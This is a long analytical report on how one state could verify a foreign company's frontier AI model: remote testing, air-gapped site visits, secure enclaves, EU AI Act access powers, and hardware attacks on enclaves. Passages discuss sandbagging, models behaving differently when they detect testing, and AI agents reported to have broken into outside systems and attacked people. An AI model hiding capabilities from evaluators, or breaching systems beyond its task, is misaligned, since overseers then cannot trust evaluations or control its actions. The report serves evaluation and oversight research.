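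Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Charnock and colleagues elsewhere say it was less than a week. Either is short by AISI's own estimates. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Tests with manual prompting and new attacks take another one to two weeks, and thorough work with outside experts takes several weeks. AISI saves time by preparing its tests and drafting its reports before access begins, but it cannot prepare for unexpected behaviour.

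The institute had also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" version similar to the one the company would release. This would give it more time, but the institute acknowledged that nobody had settled how to define "similar".

Google also uses outside tests of dangerous capabilities in its pre-release risk assessments, according to Charnock and colleagues. Companies are hard to compare in detail because developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, according to Brundage and colleagues. They also rank audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. E has to allow for a dishonest host, so it needs the kind of assurance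 found only at the highest level.

Some of the reluctance is deliberate policy. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends giving examiners only the minimum information necessary and protecting the weights and training data. It also recommends that examiners show they can handle sensitive access before they get it. That condition is reasonable when the examiner is a small company with weak security. A foreign state could meet the technical standard and still not satisfy H, whose main worry would be what E might do with the information.

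### What the host can see

Encryption protects the examiner's questions on their way to H, but in an ordinary interface H's server must decrypt them before the model can process them. H can also see when the examiner works, how many requests it sends, and which topics it returns to after a surprising answer.

Hosts can offer zero-logging, also called zero data retention, a promise to keep no copy of the requests and answers. UK AISI listed such guarantees among the things it needed, and OpenAI says it provided zero data retention to GPT-5's outside testers "where needed". E has to take the promise on trust, because it gets the same replies whether or not H keeps a copy. Even an honest host could break the promise by accident if an engineer left a debugging log running.

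Zero-logging also conflicts with ordinary security. Charnock and colleagues recommend protecting sensitive systems from examiners with audit trails that record who connected and what they did. H and E could agree to record the account, time and size of each request but not its content. H would then notice an unusual volume of requests but could not tell whether the examiner was asking about viruses or trying to copy the model through its outputs.

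A private company such as Apollo Research mainly risks losing a test it spent months building, but a government may risk much more. The AI Security Institute notes that detailed work on how AI could cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific routes to harm and the people who might take them. AI companies lack much of this information, which is one of the best reasons to let governments test their models.

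If the host and examiner are in the same country, its government can give some of the host's engineers security clearances and prosecute them if they leak. The examiner's government has no such power over engineers at a foreign host. Sending a classified question to a computer in another country already discloses it, even if the server logs nothing. The host country's intelligence service might also be able to read the server's memory without the host's knowledge.

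E could replace the classified questions with harmless ones that need similar skills. The institute uses such proxies where a direct test would be dangerous, but says they need careful validation. In the sandbagging games, training on substitute tests did not restore the hidden performance.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union has written rules for examiner access, and it also has the legal power to examine foreign companies' models itself.

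Companies sign the Code of Practice voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

The evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits and written reasoning, and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Besides the 20 business days, they should get relevant information about training data and earlier tests, enough computing power, and engineering help to find faults that might lower the scores. The code also bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators'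 express permission.

In principle, this would give an examiner most of what the capability and hidden-behaviour claims require. But the words "as appropriate" leave room for a company to offer much less, and under the code, companies are also meant to weigh deeper access against the model's security. AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and others that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, has a similar gap. Charnock and colleagues explain that it requires enough technical access to assess the characteristic under test but does not specify which operations are enough. Given the experiments on hidden abilities, that requirement should mean that examiners can fine-tune the model in any test meant to show that it cannot do something.

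*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to evaluate a model even if the company has not volunteered it for testing. The office may do this to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the company is complying when the documents it has received are not enough to judge. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code.

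Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission's access may extend to the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may include every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds for the interface, so that a company cannot obstruct a test by slowing it down, and can require the company to disable logging that would record what the Commission does.

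These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission is therefore a foreign examiner with legal power over American developers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act.

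So far, the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them.

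Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the requests also dealt with external evaluation. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the break-ins.

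None of these reports describes a demand for access to a model. Requests for information are the natural first step, because Article 92 allows a compliance evaluation only when the information already gathered is insufficient. Some governments want to go further. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

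Legal force gives companies a much stronger reason not to refuse access or break a zero-logging promise. It does less to help the Commission detect a broken promise, though an employee could report a secret log through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. E would have no such channel into H unless H agreed to create one. E's threats would also be weaker if H's developers earned little in E, and H's government might forbid them to comply.

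### What state E could establish remotely

The safeguard claim is the one E has the best chance of testing, because E can attack the released system through ordinary accounts that H does not link to it. Structured access to the filters would help E find weaknesses faster, as it did for the British and American institutes. E can also reveal few secrets by using attack methods that are already public.

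An interface can give E the helpful-only version and the fine-tuning it needs for the capability claim, but E would have to send H its questions and some of the answers.

After that, E should treat those questions as known to H. If it wanted fresh questions for three successive models, it could divide the 300 into sets of 100, but each test would then give weaker evidence. If a model fails all 100 questions in independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3%, compared with 1% if it fails all 300. It might be better to send only unclassified questions remotely and save the classified ones for a setup that hides them from H.

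Remote testing would provide even weaker evidence about hidden behaviour. The examiner could ask to run probes on the model's activations, but the host would run the code on its own computers and report the results. A dishonest host could edit those results or send back activations from a different, harmless model.

Remote testing offers almost nothing on identity, because E would see only text and numbers from a machine it cannot inspect.

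## Testing on isolated machines at a secure site

In on-site testing, E's examiners travel to H and work beside the machine that runs the model. H disconnects that machine from every outside network, which lets H allow experiments it would refuse over the internet.

### What counts as an air gap

Security engineers call this kind of isolation an air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only manually, under human control. In Shirey's example, a person carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. The definition doesn't mention Wi-Fi, and *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly".

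Data can cross an air gap only if somebody carries it, and that person can look at it first. *Logical perimeter*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, uses "air gap" for the point where a responsible person reviews what leaves a system.

With a filtered connection, such as a firewall, software decides what may pass. This difference from an air gap matters most when something fails. If H's filter failed on a one-gigabit-per-second line, the one-terabyte weights file could be copied out in about two and a quarter hours with nobody in the building. To get the same file across an air gap, someone would have to carry it out on a drive.

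An air gap also rules out tests that need internet access. In a hacking test, for example, the examiner may want the model to have a real attacker's tools, including the internet. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that this is why the institute gave internet access to the AI agents that went on to attack real people. The institute has since tightened that access and begun monitoring tests as they run, but evidently not all government testing of dangerous abilities happens on isolated machines.

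### When the weights travel instead of the examiner

"Testing at a secure site" can also mean the reverse arrangement, in which the host installs its model on a government's classified computers. These may be very well isolated, but the host has to rely on the government to guard its copy of the weights and delete it afterwards. This arrangement only partly fits the subject of this report, because the examiner's side holds the model. A company might accept it with its own government, but H would not accept it with E, because H would be giving the weights to the state it least wants to have them.

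The public record doesn't show whether recent US agreements involve this arrangement. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from across government could take part.

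The announcement adds that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models "will be tested" there, while The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* says only that the deals allow such testing. The official wording is closer to The Decoder's account. The announcement doesn't break down the 40 evaluations, so there is no basis for assuming that most of them were classified.

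The announcement also does not say where the weights are kept during a test. A classified environment could be a government computer holding a copy of the model, a secure room at the company, or a government network with a protected line to the company's own servers.

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also leaves open whether the government would hold a copy of a model or use it remotely. The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government "access" to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The conditions on that access, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, would make sense in either case.

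The administration finalised the tests in August, but a White House official gave no immediate details of the measures or of how results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

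Classified testing keeps the questions secret but gives outsiders little means of checking the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and technical staff, act as independent assessors. That could reassure American readers, but it would do little for a foreign state like E, which would still be relying on another government's institutions.

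### The case for visits, and the obstacle

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call on-site testing the preferred format because it allows full control over access to the weights and training data and lowers the risk of theft. But they judge it unfeasible for now, for legal and political reasons. States may treat a foreign inspection as an intrusion on their sovereignty and suspect the inspectors of spying, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell recommend that governments create such a body and that, in the meantime, hosts accept voluntary foreign visits that include more than black-box access.

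This is a strong argument against expecting compulsory inspections soon, but it applies less to a visit like E's, to which H has agreed. H may still fear espionage, but it can respond by choosing whom it admits and what they carry. An international agency might supply inspectors whom both states trust more, but it would still face E's technical problem of getting trustworthy results from a computer that somebody else has set up.

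### A visit by state E

Suppose E sends six people for two weeks. H receives their names in advance and can refuse anyone it suspects of working for E's intelligence service. H could also use this vetting to keep out E's best specialist in backdoors, and even if H vets honestly, it learns who E's experts are. To limit how far H can shape the team, E could propose nine people for the six places and let H reject any three without giving reasons. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information only to part of an audit team, on site, under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement would give H some reassurance, but H could hardly enforce it against an official who had returned to E.

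At the door, the examiners hand over phones, laptops, watches and drives. H needs this rule because its model fits on a pocket-sized drive and researchers have shown that an infected computer can signal to a nearby device by sound. The rule prevents E's team from consulting colleagues at home or making its own recording of the test. H's security service might also search the devices while they are in the lockers, so the team should travel with devices that contain nothing of value.

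H has prepared the machine and loaded the model. The model needs more than a desktop computer. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them would hold the trillion weights with little room to spare. H could have loaded the wrong model, or a copy trained to fail at virology.

E's questions and analysis programs arrive on a drive, which H scans for malicious software before use. E can encrypt the questions and type the key only after arriving in the room. But H's machine still has to decrypt them, and H installed its operating system, so a hidden recorder could save every question. The air gap would stop the recorder from sending them out during the visit, but H's engineers could collect them from the machine after the examiners left.

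H concedes the most during testing, when E's code can read every activation, gradient and weight on the isolated machine but cannot send them anywhere. E can therefore change its experiments as it goes, without asking H to approve each operation. However, H's staff may watch the screens and, as in remote testing, H could still falsify the results.

E's options for fine-tuning depend on how much hardware H provides. Adjusting all the weights with a common training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For H's model, that is 16 terabytes, which requires at least 114 H200s. Methods that train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged need far less memory. If the agreement doesn't specify the hardware, H can prevent an experiment by supplying too few chips.

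H might also sabotage the training, for instance with software that appears to update the model but doesn't. E can check for this by first training the model on something harmless that it cannot have been trained on before, such as the vocabulary of an invented language. If the model doesn't learn the words, something is wrong with the setup. Success rules out the crudest sabotage, but H could still have arranged for training on virology to fail.

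By the end, the machine holds E's questions and worked answers, and a model trained on them. E wants all of this erased. It can watch an engineer run the deletion, but it cannot see whether another copy exists. E cannot take the drives home because they also hold the weights. The two sides could agree to destroy the drives in front of both teams. This would be better evidence of erasure than a deletion command, but it would not remove a copy that H had hidden in another component.

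H then checks the egress, which is everything that leaves the secure environment, including scores, logs and notes. This can be very little data. Pass or fail results on 300 questions take 300 bits, or 38 bytes. A notebook with 100 pages of 2,000 characters holds 200 kilobytes, so it would take five million such notebooks to carry the weights. Notes could still reveal H's architecture or training methods, so H will want to read them, and it learns how E analyses a model by doing so. Reading the notes also lets H suppress findings it dislikes, unless the agreement limits what it may remove.

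### Inspection rooms in American courts

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem in patent cases, where a company often has to show its source code to a competitor's experts. The company typically puts the code on a computer without a network connection, in a locked room, where the experts can read it, take notes and request a limited number of printed pages.

This practice has spread to AI through copyright suits against OpenAI. In a California case brought by Sarah Silverman and other authors, the two sides agreed in 2024 on terms for inspecting the company's training data. According to Futurism, the authors' representatives would work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no access to the internet or shared networks. They would have to show identification, sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their electronics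 outside. They could take notes but not copy any of the data. A federal magistrate judge adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI in New York. The court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The publishers' experts also had to search several hundred terabytes of training data, which takes far more computing than reading code. OpenAI gave them laptops in a room in San Francisco, which they used to search the data on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on larger hardware. OpenAI says it managed firewalls and a virtual private network for the inspection, so this setup was a filtered connection, although the judge called it a "very, very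 tightly controlled environment".

The inspection began in October 2024, after months of negotiation. In a joint letter to the court on 1 November, the publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room and had already found millions of the publishers' works in the data, but were "nowhere near done".

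OpenAI answered in the same letter that the publishers' consultants had apparently caused the failures by overwhelming the file system with malformed searches. It wrote that it had installed hundreds of tools, but that the requests also included audio software and software that didn't exist. It added that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly. A reader of the letter can't tell who was right, and E likewise couldn't tell who was at fault if H's machine kept crashing.

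Then, on 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of their two virtual machines, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* calls the deletion accidental and reports that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work. E has good reason to worry about H secretly keeping files, but E can also lose its own results, as the publishers did, because H controls the storage. E should agree with H beforehand on daily backups inside the room, a trial run of all the software, and extra days to replace any lost to breakdowns.

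OpenAI's lawyers had told the court in September 2024 that the company lacked tools to search the training data efficiently, which was one reason the publishers had to search it themselves. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had already run several searches for their content and concealed this for two years. They relied on testimony that an OpenAI witness gave in April, after the court had ordered a second deposition. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

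If the allegation is true, the publishers spent weeks in a locked room looking for something the host could have told them. E should therefore ask for H's own virology results before the visit. But E could not ask a judge to order a second deposition and punish false statements, as the publishers could. The publishers' task was also easier because they were inspecting documents, whereas a model might behave differently when inspected.

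### What state E could establish on site

H can give E deeper access in this room than through an interface, because the walls and the lack of a network connection protect the weights no matter what E's code does. The air gap mainly protects H, and E's evidence still comes from a machine that H prepared. But E gains some protection too, because H's engineers cannot secretly adjust the model from another building during the test if the machine really is disconnected.

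This setup helps E most in testing the capability claim. E can fine-tune a helpful-only version on correct virology answers, try other methods if that fails, and use its invented language to confirm that training works. A high score would be convincing because H has little reason to fake a dangerous capability. A low score would be good evidence about the model tested, but if H had brought one that never learned virology, fine-tuning would have no knowledge to recover. As in remote testing, E would also have to assume that H knows its questions.

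To look for hidden behaviour, E could use activations and gradients and run any experiments it chose. The sandbagging games suggest that even this might not be enough. Isolation may also make hidden behaviour harder to detect, because a model that usually searches the web could infer from the missing connection that it is being tested. E could bring a simulated internet on its drive, but building a convincing one would take a lot of work.

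A visit is a poor way to test the safeguard claim, and remote testing suits it better. The released system may include filters, monitoring and account bans that work across many of H's servers, and a copy on one isolated machine would leave some of them out.

To confirm that it tested the same model H deploys, E could take home a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if even one weight did. The code would be small enough for H to check quickly. But E would need a fingerprint from the servers that H's customers use to compare it with, and would have to trust that H's machine computed the first one correctly.

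## How a secure enclave hides the model and the test from each other

In both remote and on-site testing, E's questions end up in readable form on a computer that H controls. A secure enclave uses features built into the processor to encrypt its working memory, which should stop even the machine's owner from reading it, and to produce signed evidence of which software it is running.

Chip makers designed today's enclaves for businesses that process private data on rented computers. The computer's owner normally controls the hypervisor, a program that divides one machine among several customers, and can use it to read any customer's data in memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a customer's whole share of the machine from the hypervisor. NVIDIA has extended this protection to GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in a large AI model.

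### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public key. As Trask and colleagues explain, anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) add in *AMD SEV-SNP* that on AMD processors the key also depends on the version of the firmware, the chip's built-in software. An update therefore gives the chip a new key, and outsiders can reject signatures from versions with known flaws.

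When someone starts an enclave, the processor creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The hypervisor still controls when the enclave runs, but it can read only encrypted data. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops.

During a test, H's weights would sit mostly in the memory of the GPUs, so the enclave's protection has to cover the GPUs too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways of joining a GPU to an enclave. The processor and GPU can pass encrypted data through a part of memory that the whole machine can read or, on newer hardware, encrypt the connection itself. Each GPU has its own burned-in key and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

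The chip then has to record what software the enclave is running. It does this with a hash, a fingerprint like the one E might take of the weights. An AMD processor loads the enclave's initial software one small block, or page, at a time and updates the hash after each one:

new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 384-bit output. Each hashing step includes the previous result, so the final value, called the measurement, depends on every page and the order in which the pages were loaded. The measurement alone covers only the software present at startup, so each layer must measure the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that conducts the test.

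When E asks for proof, the chip signs a report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic version as a formula:

report = Sign(private key; measurement, nonce)

The nonce is a random number that E chooses for this one request. Without it, H could start software that keeps E's questions private, save the signed report, switch to software that copies the questions, and send E the old report. The nonce lets E detect this because the old report would contain the wrong number.

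H could also forward a fresh report from a real enclave while E's connection ended at an ordinary computer next to it. To prevent this, the enclave creates its own key pair and includes the public key, or a hash of it, in the signed report. E encrypts its questions with the public key, so only the software described in the report can read them.

Before sending anything, E checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, the nonce is right, the firmware is recent, the enclave's debugging mode is off, and the measurement matches the value it expects. H makes the same checks before sending its weights. This process is called attestation.

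E needs a way to establish the expected measurement, because E cannot tell from a measurement alone whether the program protects E's questions or steals them. E could read the program's source code, but building the same source twice often gives slightly different files, and so different measurements, for example because the build tool inserts the time. Developers can remove these differences to make the build reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file. E can then read the code, build it, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the report. E could also rely on others to do this. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

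Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their source is closed. E has to trust Intel or AMD for those layers. But every customer gets the same firmware, so H could not easily install a special version for E's visit.

### From one user to two

All of this protects one user from the owner of the machine. H and E need protection from each other, which an enclave does not provide automatically, because the software inside it can read both sides' secrets. If H wrote a program that sent H a copy of E's questions, the chip would still sign a valid report about that program.

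Trask and colleagues illustrate the solution with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the code, check the attestation and enter their balances. If they have $40 million and $55 million, the poorer one learns only that the other has more than $40 million. Neither has to trust the other, since both know what the program does.

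An AI test is harder because the code is secret as well as the data. The code that runs H's model reveals its architecture, and E's grading code may reveal which laboratory steps E's biologists consider dangerous. But if H cannot read E's code, H has to worry that the code copies the weights into the results.

The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code but restricts what the hidden parts can do. Even a secret model design is built from elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers, that are available in open-source libraries like PyTorch and JAX. H can hide which operations its code performs and in what order. A checking program then confirms that the hidden lines use only operations on an agreed list, none of which can open a network connection or write data where it might leave the enclave. E cannot tell what the hidden code computes, but it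 knows the code cannot send E's questions out. E can redact its grading code under the same restrictions.

A test between H and E would then go as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave, which gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. If their code has to fit closely together, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to develop against.
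4. H uploads its weights and code, and E uploads its questions and code, through encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's partly redacted code and approves or rejects it.
6. The enclave runs the code only if both have approved, and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should get them.

The list of permitted operations stops hidden code from sending data out, but it does not ensure that the code runs the model faithfully. Additions and multiplications are enough to build almost any function, including one that gives worse answers whenever a question mentions a virus. H could do the same by uploading weakened weights, so E would have that worry even if H redacted nothing. The rule is also hard to follow in practice. When Google put one of its own models through such a test, some of the code could not be inspected or checked against the list.

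An enclave could help E most with fine-tuning, because E's training code could use the correct virology answers without showing them to H. But adjusting all of H's weights would take at least 114 GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes protection across up to eight. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as future work. Until enclaves support larger clusters, E would probably have to train a small add-on instead.

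E could run probes on the model's activations in the same way, but it would need H's approval for each new program, which it wouldn't need on site. A researcher following up a strange result might need dozens of programs.

### What the guarantee depends on

The case for trusting an enclave can be written as an argument:

1. The chip makers are honest.
2. The signing keys are secret.
3. The software in the enclave has no flaw that H or E can exploit.
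4. Nobody who has physical possession of the machine breaks its protections.
5. The results that both sides approved reveal little.
6. Therefore H learns little about E's questions, and E learns little about H's model beyond the agreed results.

E cannot check whether the chip makers are honest. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a fake chip or build in a way to read the memory. Trask and colleagues argue that the machine's owner would have to collude with the manufacturer to cheat a user. That is a good reason for confidence if the user is an ordinary business that neither would gain much by cheating. It is a weaker reason for E, because H's government might be able to compel a manufacturer under its control. E also has to trust two companies, since the processor comes from Intel or AMD and the GPUs from NVIDIA.

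The keys are not always safe. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reported the extraction of the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attack requires control of the machine's software but can be done without opening the machine. Someone with the root secret can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version would not protect E. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had disclosed earlier. This should not reassure E, because AMD designed its version-specific keys to keep flaws in old firmware from endangering newer versions, and H would have the control the attack requires. E can at least refuse reports from Milan processors, because AMD certifies each processor family separately.

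The software assumption is doubtful for any program as large as an operating system. Attestation identifies the software by its measurement but does not establish that it is free of mistakes. The measurement can also be incomplete. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and others, who found that a malicious host could insert code into an enclave's operating system through data that the startup measurement left out.

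A host can also learn from a program's timing and memory access patterns without decrypting anything. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that traces memory access in Intel's enclaves from outside, and AMD's *SNPeek* describes a similar tool for AMD's enclaves. AMD considers such techniques already known and outside what its enclaves are meant to prevent, though its newer processors block some of them. At a minimum, H could probably estimate the length of the model's answers. Memory patterns might reveal more, because a model looks up each token at a different place in a table. H also has reason to worry if the enclave runs on someone else's machine. Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights through patterns in encrypted memory.

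The results are what the two sides can control most. Duddu and He warn that a model in an enclave can still leak its private inputs through its outputs. If H received the model's answers, it could work out many of E's questions from them. The full answers should therefore stay in the enclave or go only to E, though even then they could reveal something about the model. If each test returned 300 bits of pass or fail marks, E's hidden code would need about 27 billion tests to leak H's weights, but one test would be more than enough to reveal how many layers the model has. H could insist on releasing only the total score, which carries about eight bits, but then E would not know which questions the model could answer.

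### Attacks by someone who holds the machine

The premise about physical possession is the weakest one for rival states. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's security model assumes the company running the hypervisor is hostile, but that whoever houses the machine will not attack the hardware. In a commercial cloud, the same company usually does both. E uses the enclave because it does not trust H, but if the enclave is in H's building, E still has to trust H not to tamper with the machine.

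In 2025, researchers showed that such tampering has become cheap. Three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, each use a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the WireTap and Battering RAM devices at $50 to $1,000. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), those two attacks worked on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM also affects AMD's enclaves.

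*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the threat to current servers with DDR5 memory. The researchers built their device for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign false reports for a computer that had no enclave protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, so that AI programs ran unprotected while appearing to run in a protected GPU. They extracted secret keys from a program inside an enclave on AMD's newest processors.

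Intel responded to the research by saying it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports fixes, released starting in December 2025, for a different physical attack that AMD also considers out of scope.

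An update will not fix this weakness, because it is in the hardware. Current server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way each time, which leaves patterns an attacker can exploit. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. H's model could not run in 512 megabytes, so E cannot use the old design.

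H could buy another Intel server, extract its key in private, and use the key to sign a false report for an ordinary computer. E would see a valid signature, send its 300 questions, and never find out that H had read them. A guard beside the test machine would not prevent this, because H would not have to tamper with that machine.

A better defence is for E to accept reports only from specific chips it knows have always been in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues suggest such lists, and AMD's reports can include an identifier for the chip. Some cloud providers use an alternative signing key that leaves the identifier out, so E should ask for reports that contain it. *TEE Anchor* also notes that machines in guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. The guards help E only if they do not work for H, but if E supplies them, H's weights are at risk. Rival states would therefore have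 to agree on the site as well as the chips.

### Computing on encrypted data instead

Cryptographers can hide both the model and the questions without a protected chip. In homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on data without decrypting it, and only the owner of the key can read the answer. In secure multi-party computation, H's and E's computers exchange scrambled messages and compute the result together, without either one holding both sides' secrets. The secrecy these methods provide rests on mathematics, so an attack on an enclave's memory or signing keys would not undermine it.

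Multi-party computation is much slower than an enclave. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, both ways on NVIDIA H100 chips. Each test item took 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation, about 230 times as long. Multi-party computation would also require the two computers to exchange 39 gigabytes of data per item, or about 199,000 gigabytes for 5,153 items. That version assumed that both sides would follow the agreed procedure and that both knew the model's architecture, but E could not count on H to follow the procedure, and H would object to revealing the architecture.

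Cryptographic methods are still much slower than enclaves. In September 2026, Duddu and He wrote that running language models with these methods reportedly takes hundreds of seconds per token. At even 100 seconds per token, 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take almost a year if the model produced them one after another. With an enclave, NVIDIA measured a slowdown of roughly 1% to 8% on a model with 397 billion weights.

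Multiple-choice questions would take less time, because the model needs to produce only one token for each. At 100 seconds per token, 300 of them would take a little over eight hours. But H's model has more than 140 times as many weights as Llama2-7B. A multiple-choice test also would not show whether the model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

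## What the enclave pilots did and did not show

An enclave is fast enough for two organisations to run a test in it, and organisations have tried this in two pilots. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analysing data without handing it over, took part in both. Its open-source program PySyft shows each side's code to the other for approval, then runs the approved code in the enclave. In 2024, staff from OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI rehearsed the procedure with public material. In 2026, Google let two outside examiners, one of them a foreign government's institute, use the procedure on one of Google's closed models.

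### A rehearsal with public data

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the 2024 trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. The trial used no secret material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, instead of one of its own models, and UK AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, instead of a confidential test.

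Each organisation kept its files on its own servers, along with a made-up version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the made-up versions and submitted it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how it would run. Both organisations read and approved the program. Attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the enclave, which combined an H100 with an AMD processor on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The real files then entered the enclave over an encrypted channel, the researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down.

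All this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing the program and agreeing on it.

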